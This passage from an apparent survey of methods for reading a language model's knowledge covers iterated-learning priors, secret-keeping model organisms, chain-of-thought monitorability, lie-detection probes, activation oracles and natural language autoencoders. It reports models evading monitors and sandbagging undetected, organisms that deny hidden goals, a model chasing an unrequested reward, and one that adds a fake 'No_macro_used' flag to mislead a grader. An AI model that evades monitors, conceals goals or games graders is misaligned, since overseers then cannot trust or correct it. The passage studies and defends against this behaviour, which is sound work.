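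In the long run, the share a of guesses that are A must satisfy a = 0.867a + 0.531(1 − a), which gives a = 0.80, the prior. If a chain starts at B, the chance of A approaches 0.80 quickly, reaching 0.53 after one round, 0.71 after two and 0.79 after four.

The result depends on the model sampling from its posterior. Suppose it always picks the likelier type instead, guessing A after heads and B after tails. The long-run share of A is then 0.75 for any prior between 0.25 and 0.875, so the chain reveals almost nothing about the prior. The researchers must also generate data in the way the model assumes. If the model assumed that type A lands heads only 60% of the time, but the researchers flipped a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the share of A would settle at 0.85 even with posterior sampling.

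*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) argues that one of the original findings could have arisen because the sampling assumption fails. Zhu and Griffiths had shown GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips, asked how many heads to expect in another hundred, and used the answer to generate the next ten flips. The chains ended up near 0% or 100% heads, as they do with people. If this result reflects GPT-4's prior, that prior puts most of its weight on coins that almost always land on the same side.

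Cui and Yu point out that a model with no such expectation could produce the same pattern by copying the observed proportion. If it sees 7 heads in 10, it predicts 70 in 100. The number of heads then changes randomly from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10 and stays there. Chains that start with 7 heads end at all heads 70% of the time and at all tails 30% of the time, so the supposed prior depends on the starting data. Cui and Yu therefore propose running chains from different starts and comparing where they settle.

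In their coin experiments, GPT-4o-mini failed this test and behaved much like the copying model. Two Claude models and Llama 3.1 70B each settled on the same distribution from every starting point, and none of these distributions was concentrated at the extremes. On life expectancy, all the models they tested passed. The lifespan results therefore seem more reliable than the coin results, although Cui and Yu did not retest the original GPT-4.

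However, a chain can pass this check and still give the wrong prior. With the model that always picks the likelier coin type, the chain's results would also stop depending on its starting point, but it would still give 0.75 instead of 0.80. A better check is whether the recovered prior predicts other decisions. Zhu and Griffiths did this for judgments about how strongly a protein affects a gene, and the results modestly support the recovered prior. For proteins that switch the gene on, its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's new judgments, against 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch it off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior had a slightly larger typical error.

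They also applied the method to questions about the future, which GPT-4 tended to avoid when asked directly, and obtained a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI. There is nothing comparable to check that date against.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Models express their estimates badly, and they may also conceal what they know. To study concealment, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained three kinds of model organism to use a piece of information while denying that they had it.

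The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* introduced this kind of model. The word does not appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from examples of hints. Another model follows a coded instruction but will not reveal it. The last model gives advice suited to a user of one gender but claims not to know the user's gender. Before testing any elicitation method, the researchers confirmed that the models used their secrets. For instance, when asked to give hints about a word of its choice, the Taboo model consistently chose the secret one.

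A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus any output from an elicitation technique. When the exchange was a direct question about the secret, the secret-keeping model often refused to answer, which gave the auditor no useful information.

The most effective techniques still used only the model's words. They had the model continue a text that the researchers had begun, rather than answer a question. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. They worked much less well on the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that word.

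Other techniques translated the model's activations into words or recognisable features. These readings helped the auditor on ordinary conversations, while the same readings from a model without the secret mostly did not, so they contained information about the secret. On direct questions, these techniques helped less than the text-continuation techniques. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it.

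In an earlier draft of the study, which was more favourable to reading activations, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models on little besides their secrets. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the Taboo word unrealistically easy to find, so they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation for the current version. The ranking of the methods could change again with other models, since these secrets were simple and came from a single round of fine-tuning. The auditor also saw only one exchange, and a longer conversation might have uncovered some of the secrets without any special technique.

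In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided the artificial training by using Chinese models that censor political topics. Asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, for example, these models often give false answers but sometimes give correct ones, which shows that they have the information. The researchers tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The models became more truthful most reliably when the researchers changed the format so that they no longer replied as a chat assistant, showed them examples of truthful answers, or fine-tuned them on honesty in unrelated matters, though none of these methods removed every falsehood.

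When the researchers showed a censored model its own answers and asked whether they were false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. A model that gives a false answer may therefore still identify it as false when asked separately, which is encouraging for an overseer who can only ask the model questions. But the researchers could confirm this only because they knew the facts, and the owner of the vault does not.

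### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which an overseer can read. If the kidney model wrote that about 2% of such patients are ill, the overseer would know why it sent the patient home. The reasoning can also show that the model is thinking about its evaluator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes passages in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI calls this verbalized metagaming and emphasises that it measures only what appears in the text, so a model may still have considered its evaluator even if its chain of thought doesn't mention it.

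This source of evidence is getting weaker. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, uses monitorability to mean how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra can better control what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include such information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

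OpenAI said that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitors, and that the model broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in seemingly unrelated text, and took this to mean that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Some outside experts were more worried about future models. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before writing a word. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

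## Reading beliefs from activations with probes

A probe takes a model's activations as its input, so it does not need a readable chain of thought. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. Training the probe changes only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. Running a linear probe takes very little extra compute, since the language model computes the activations anyway.

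### Building and testing a probe

The developer starts with statements known to be true or false. Facts about city locations and Spanish-to-English translations are common choices because their labels are beyond doubt and a capable model almost certainly agrees with them. If the model believed that Lyon was in Spain, labeling that statement "false" would record the developer's belief, not the model's. The developer should also include negated statements, such as "Lyon is not in Spain". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that early truth probes failed on negations, which suggested that they had learned something that was only correlated with truth in their training data.

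The developer then runs each statement through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer, which is one stage of the network's computation. Early layers contain little information about truth, and late ones tend to reflect whatever the model is about to output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as it is at the best layer. If the best layer scores 0.90, this is the first layer to reach 0.88.

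Researchers must also choose which tokens' activations to probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses the last token of the answer, on the grounds that the model has fully committed to being honest or deceptive by then. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) averages over the whole answer. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, prefer the marker that ends the model's turn, because it is the same in every example and has little meaning of its own.

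Most researchers fit the classifier with logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate true from false examples. An activation vector has thousands of numbers, so many sets of weights may fit the training data, and a penalty on large weights helps limit overfitting. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the difference as w. Mallen and colleagues found that this probe generalized better from easy questions to hard ones.

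The next step is to test the probe on a different kind of statement, since a good score on more city facts would be little evidence that it can detect lies. Finally, the developer needs a threshold for flagging cases, because AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks them. Developers commonly set it so that the probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

A threshold that suits one kind of text may not suit another. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by four open models. In one part of it, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. A probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B ranked these lies well but caught none of them at the 1% threshold. The number of false alarms an overseer can accept depends on how rare lies are.

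### Contrast-consistent search

Probes of this kind need labels, and nobody can label the cases that worry an overseer most. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that doesn't need labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers wrote one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". They recorded the activations for both, then subtracted the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and did the same for the "No" texts. This stops the probe from simply detecting which word comes last. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises

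[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. A probe that always answered 0.5 would make the first term zero, but its loss would be 0.25 because of the second term. To answer the question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here gives an 85% chance of "Yes". Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.05, so the researchers need another way to determine which end of the scale means "true".

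Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions in one model's prompt to mislead it lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found something that stayed the same when the model's answers changed.

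But a low loss does not show that a probe tracks truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. Its loss is 0, lower than the 0.05 of the probe that was sensibly confident about cats.

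The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training would find one in real activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distractions to a set of film reviews. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. When each prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's, though the researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether her word matched the proposed answer. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout.

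*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness to an assumption CCS makes about truth. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS assumes that truth is the most prominent difference that remains. Adding more consistency conditions may not help much, because any coherent person's beliefs satisfy them too. A model that can predict what its evaluator would say may represent the evaluator's beliefs, and nothing in CCS selects the model's own beliefs instead.

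### The "quirky" models

An overseer has labels for easy cases, so the practical question is whether a probe trained on them still works when the questions get harder and the model's answers are wrong. The best evidence from 2023–24 comes from Mallen and colleagues, who fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, the error is to add one to the first digit of the sum. For 23 + 45, the model labels 68 as correct when the prompt names Alice and 78 as correct when it names Bob.

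A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn either to detect the correct answer or to predict what the model is about to say, because the two always match for Alice, though they differ for Bob. In the same way, the vault's two possible reporters agree on every case that people can check.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the correct answer. The researchers set a floor, using a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and a ceiling, using a probe trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method closed 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, closing about three quarters of the gap. Probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers.

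CCS closed 54% of the gap when trained on the easy questions. Because it needs no labels, it could also train on the easy and hard questions together, but then it closed 15%. Its one advantage was that it rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers.

The researchers also tried to detect unusual activations instead of reading the answer from them. They recorded the typical pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions and flagged large departures from it. The method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, without training on any examples of errors.

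These results are encouraging, but the set-up was favourable. Each model had learned to give correct answers for Alice, so it could be expected to keep computing them. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, and the researchers knew the answers to even the hardest questions.

### What a probe may track instead of belief

A probe for truth can go wrong when another feature tracks truth in its training data, as this invented example shows. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first reflecting whether an answer is true and the second whether it follows instructions. In the training set, true answers average (1, 3) and false ones (−1, −3), because the true answers followed instructions and the false ones didn't. The difference between the averages gives the weights (2, 6). A true answer that breaks an instruction, with activations (1, −3), then scores 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16, so the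 probe classifies it as false with high confidence. If half of the true answers and half of the false ones in training had broken instructions, the averages would have been (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the weights would have been (2, 0), and the same answer would have scored +2.

von Klinski and colleagues found this problem in almost every earlier probe they tested. They asked Llama 3.3 70B for a sum and told it to put the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers higher, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception did so badly on other tests that its success here means little.

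A probe may also track what a named person believes. To test this, the researchers told the model about a character who privately holds a false belief ("Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13") and might or might not express it. Three of the earlier probes still ranked the true answers first every time, but a probe trained on bare factual statements scored 0.62, and one trained on role-play scored 0.64.

They then had models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and compared the characters' false answers with the ordinary assistant's true ones. Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. The probes could have scored this well by detecting the instruction to play a character, so the researchers placed both answers after that same instruction. One probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44. The score of another, which reads the activations after the model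 is asked "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

These scores depend on whose beliefs define a lie. The researchers call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant says when it has no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther therefore lies about the shape of the Earth, even if the character is sincere. This definition makes sense for safety, since users see the same falsehood either way, but a probe that tracks the character's beliefs is not obviously wrong about the model.

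A probe can also detect whether a claim is commonly believed instead of whether the model believes it. The natural test is a set of questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as TruthfulQA, which Casademunt and colleagues used to check their probes for Chinese models. A bad score is ambiguous, though, because the model may share the misconception. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only questions that the default assistant answered correctly. In a related test, they showed the model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded falsehood, which made false answers more likely than true ones. The probes trained on plain true and false statements scored at least 0.98 on this test, but one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest scored 0.40.

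Their remedy was to add training questions on which the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, while the labels still record the truth. The resulting linear probe scored perfectly on all three special tests, but it was designed to pass them. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, because its training data included no characters. There are probably other confusions that nobody has identified, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on the characters.

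A probe may also track wording instead of belief. Al Zami and colleagues looked at Llama replies that all read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Detectors built by contrasting honest and deceptive role-play did no better on these than random directions could. Another detector was built by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, always followed by the same scripted denial. It separated the lies from the honest replies on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* checks for the influence of style with honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate speech and sarcasm.

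Even without such confusions, a model may represent different kinds of falsehood differently. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on every type at once worked well on all of them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on simple facts, tested them on ten deception datasets, and concluded that the probes detect intent rather than content. If so, they might miss a model that simulates its evaluator without intending to deceive.

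### Larger probes and more varied lies

The strongest recent results come from training probes on many kinds of falsehood at once. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement the model should know is false. In nearly all of these, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the labels don't depend on which model is being probed. The data are mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning.

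They trained four types of probe on nine open models: five sizes of Qwen3.5, three of Nemotron-3, and Kimi K3. The simplest type averages linear probes from six layers. The most flexible, which they call the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads those six layers across the whole last exchange. One other type also covers the whole exchange, and the remaining two, including the simplest, read only one token. To use a probe, they usually add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and take the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". This cancels out whatever the context adds to both scores.

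For sabotage, they used two collections of simulated computer tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which they told an AI agent to pursue a hidden side task alongside its normal work. The best probes detected steps towards the side task with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agent's actions as text. The difference was larger at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor.

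These figures probably make the probes look somewhat better than they are. The text monitors could not see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the probes read activations that could reflect the agent's instructions. The researchers also set each detector's 1% threshold on the same episodes they used to test it. However, the probes cost far less to run, and on SHADE-Arena they were still improving when the training data ran out.

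The researchers also tested lies that no one could identify from the transcript alone. In one test, a model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question all ten times it was asked, and then a hint pushed it towards another answer. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest answers, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the resulting lies on the larger models and wrongly flagged at most 7% of honest answers. On the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models, the two probes that read the whole exchange wrongly flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers.

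Another test used the politically censored questions from Casademunt and colleagues. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the simplest probe caught only 17% of Kimi K3's false answers at its preset threshold, while the two that read the whole exchange caught all of them and flagged no honest answers.

The last test used eight model organisms, each with a hidden goal or secret that it denies. The researchers asked each organism about its own goal and about the others' goals. The same denial could be a lie from one organism and honest from another, so wording alone could not identify the lies. The axial probe scored above 0.90 on five of the eight organisms.

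One organism steers customers towards a fictional cloud provider only if the system prompt says they are enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may "believe" it has no such goal. An audit run under the wrong prompt could therefore miss a harmful goal.

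Seven of the organisms came from *Did you lie?* (2026), whose best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on them. In a similar comparison, the axial probe reached 0.94. At least about half of this improvement came from the larger probe, and the rest came from other differences such as the training data.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the axial probe with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They gave it each organism's activations and asked, "Did the assistant respond truthfully?" The table shows six of the eight organisms. "Lies caught" is the share of lies flagged when the threshold is set to flag at most 2% of honest answers.

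| What the organism denies | Probe AUROC | Oracle AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring a cloud provider | 1.00 | 1.00 | 94% | 99% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.89 | 37% | 31% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.93 | 17% | 44% |
| Knowing the user is female | 0.81 | 0.99 | 48% | 92% |
| Knowing the user is male | 0.83 | 0.98 | 25% | 88% |
| Underperforming at maths | 0.63 | 0.80 | 5% | 6% |

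The probe has a high AUROC on lies about inventing citations but misses nearly two thirds of them at this threshold. Both methods also fail on the maths organism. When the researchers put an example of the organism deliberately underperforming earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this to mean that the organism may not otherwise believe it has the goal. The example may instead have raised the AUROC by putting evidence of the lie into the conversation.

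The simplest method did about as well as either. The researchers asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next word. This gave a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the probe's. These organisms had learned to deny their goals, but not to hide the lie when asked a follow-up question.

The oracle had more information than the probe because it received the activations from all 64 layers and every token. It also takes far more compute to run, and the researchers warn that, unlike a probe, it may not be immune to collusion because it shares most of its weights with the model it examines.

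## Turning activations into written descriptions

A probe scores a single property, which the developer has to choose before training the probe. A lie probe might flag a model's claim that it has no hidden goal, but the overseer could not learn from the score what the goal is. An overseer who suspected that the model favours one cloud provider could train a probe for that, but an overseer without that suspicion wouldn't know to train it. A written description of the model's activations could mention something that nobody had thought to look for.

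An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations or answers questions about them. Developers can train one on questions whose answers they know, or train it to write text from which another model can reconstruct the activations.

### Learning from questions with known answers

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) uses supervised learning to fine-tune a decoder, which is another language model, to answer questions about activations. This requires correct answers to train on, which nobody can write by looking at the numbers, so the researchers use conversations whose properties they already know. For example, if a system prompt tells an assistant to be formal, they record activations from the conversation and pair them with the question "What is the assistant's tone?" and the answer "Formal and professional". The decoder is trained to give this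 answer when it receives the activations and the question. In some examples, the activations come only from the user's message and the reply, so the decoder can't get the answer from the instruction's own activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on more varied data and called them activation oracles. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At an early layer, the oracle has its own activation h at each placeholder, and the researchers add the examined model's activation v, rescaled to the length of h:

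h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of thousands, with h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20). The length of h is 5, so rescaling v to that length gives (0, 5), and adding this to h gives h′ = (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of any size. Torrielli and colleagues report that an earlier design, which replaced h instead of adding to it, made the activations grow by about five orders of magnitude during training.

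Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples from three tasks. The oracles answered questions about system prompts, answered yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive, and predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations they received. The third task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training took only 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters.

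The researchers then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models, although they had trained them only on activations from the models before fine-tuning. On the Taboo models, which give hints about a secret word without writing it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Another model secretly followed coded instructions, and the oracle was right about them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. An oracle can also describe the difference between two models. The researchers subtracted a model's original activations from its activations after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. From the result, the oracle identified the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the prompt had nothing to do with finance.

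An oracle can score well on many tests without extracting anything about the model's beliefs, because it can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people. They gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked for her favourite food or sport. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. The oracles therefore recover some information that is absent from the text, though it's unclear how much of it the activations contain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

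Supervised training also requires known answers. Developers can write an instruction about tone and then ask the oracle about tone, but they can't label an ordinary model's goals that way. The question can also mislead the oracle by suggesting what a plausible answer would be about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewordings changed their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about an assistant's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

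### Describing an activation so that another model can rebuild it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders to avoid both problems. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to restore it from the compressed version. Here the input is an activation and the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English. The method uses the original model, which stays unchanged, and two modified copies of it:

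1. The researchers run text through the original model and record an activation h from one layer, scaled to length 1.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with h in place of one token. It writes a description z.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only z and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Training changes both copies to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

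Plain copies of the model can't do this at first. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer as an input token. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They fine-tune the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The verbalizer thus first learns to imitate another model's guesses about what an activation contains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

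After the warm start, the verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors. The reconstructor learns to predict the original activation from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start.

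The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average had a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor had one of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. In practice it was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 in the trained autoencoders. Even the best of these failed to recover about a fifth of the variance, and an overseer can't tell from the score whether the missing part matters.

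The method takes a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the stage after the warm start took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the compute needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This worked well when a model had fabricated a record, because the descriptions mentioned the fabrication almost equally often throughout the fabricated passage. It worked badly on the Taboo models, where the secret word shows up mostly at the start of the reply and averaging dilutes it.

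### Why the description need not be true

A description can reduce the squared error without being true or even meaningful. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "The user is angry" for every activation from French text and "The user is calm" for every activation from English text. The reconstructor could learn to turn the first sentence into a typical French activation and the second into a typical English one. The error would fall even though the choice of sentence depends only on the language of the text, not on the user's mood.

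There is some evidence that a description can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, developed independently by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Linear probes still classified the same activations better. Chalnev took the high retrieval rate mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests single claims by reversing them and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. It finds cases where the reconstruction depends on a claim's wording even though the claim is false.

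Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not require faithful descriptions. They credit the warm start and the penalty for keeping the text readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. They also checked whether the trained verbalizers were encoding information in the wording of the descriptions rather than in their meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning. But this check would not catch the code in the invented example, since "angry" and "calm" remain different words in French.

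The better reason to take the descriptions seriously is that they help with tasks other than reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify when a book was written, the age group of a blog's author, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model had computed but couldn't report. This test suits weaker models, because Claude Opus 4.8 could do much better from the text alone.

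But training longer does not reliably make the descriptions more useful. All the abilities Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became less informative about when books were written and how the model had solved maths problems, while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer may have replaced this information with details more useful for rebuilding the activation. An overseer who stopped training at the highest FVE might therefore get a worse tool than one who stopped earlier.

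### The odd-number case

In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions appear to show what a model was responding to. The user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. The system prompt contains a line of code that gives a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. The model always gives an odd number without that line, but with it the model almost always gives an even one, such as 42, and never mentions the reward.

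The descriptions of the model's activations mention a reward for even numbers, a suspicion that it may be in a test of its alignment, and both odd and even candidate answers before the model commits to one. An overseer who saw only "42" might think the model had misunderstood the request or made a mistake.

But a verbalizer could produce the same description if the activation merely contained a trace of the word "reward" from the prompt, whether or not it affected the answer. The researchers therefore tested whether the description pointed to a cause. They chose the final character of the code's closing tag, where the model strongly represents the reward, and took a description of the activation there. They changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout, so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They then passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted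 one result from the other:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original).

The difference Δ is the reconstructor's estimate of how the activation would change if the model believed even numbers were penalised. The researchers averaged Δ over five descriptions of the same activation, scaled it, and added it to the model's activation at that one character, a kind of intervention called steering. If the reward did not influence the answer, adding Δ should have no more effect than adding a random vector of the same size.

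The reward edit made the model give odd numbers much more often than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than an earlier experiment on rhyme, in which they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of an unfinished couplet. The model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, but that edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. The reward edit does not favour any particular number, so the model has to infer that an odd answer is now better.

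Still, the experiment shows only that the model's choice responds to a change from reward to penalty at that point, but it doesn't show that every claim in the description is true. For instance, the claim that the model suspects a test could be false without affecting the result. The behaviour is also fragile, because the share of even answers depends on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt. The researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

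A less artificial case had come up earlier, during testing of Claude Mythos Preview before its release. The task instructions prohibited macros, which are short commands that expand into longer ones. The model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The written descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

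Steering takes more work than reading a description, but reading alone may reveal little about causes. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by showing Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and checked whether the answer changed. A second model then tried to predict, from a description of the activation at the square, whether the square had caused the mistake. Its performance stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of the autoencoder's training, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

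### Invented details and how to spot them

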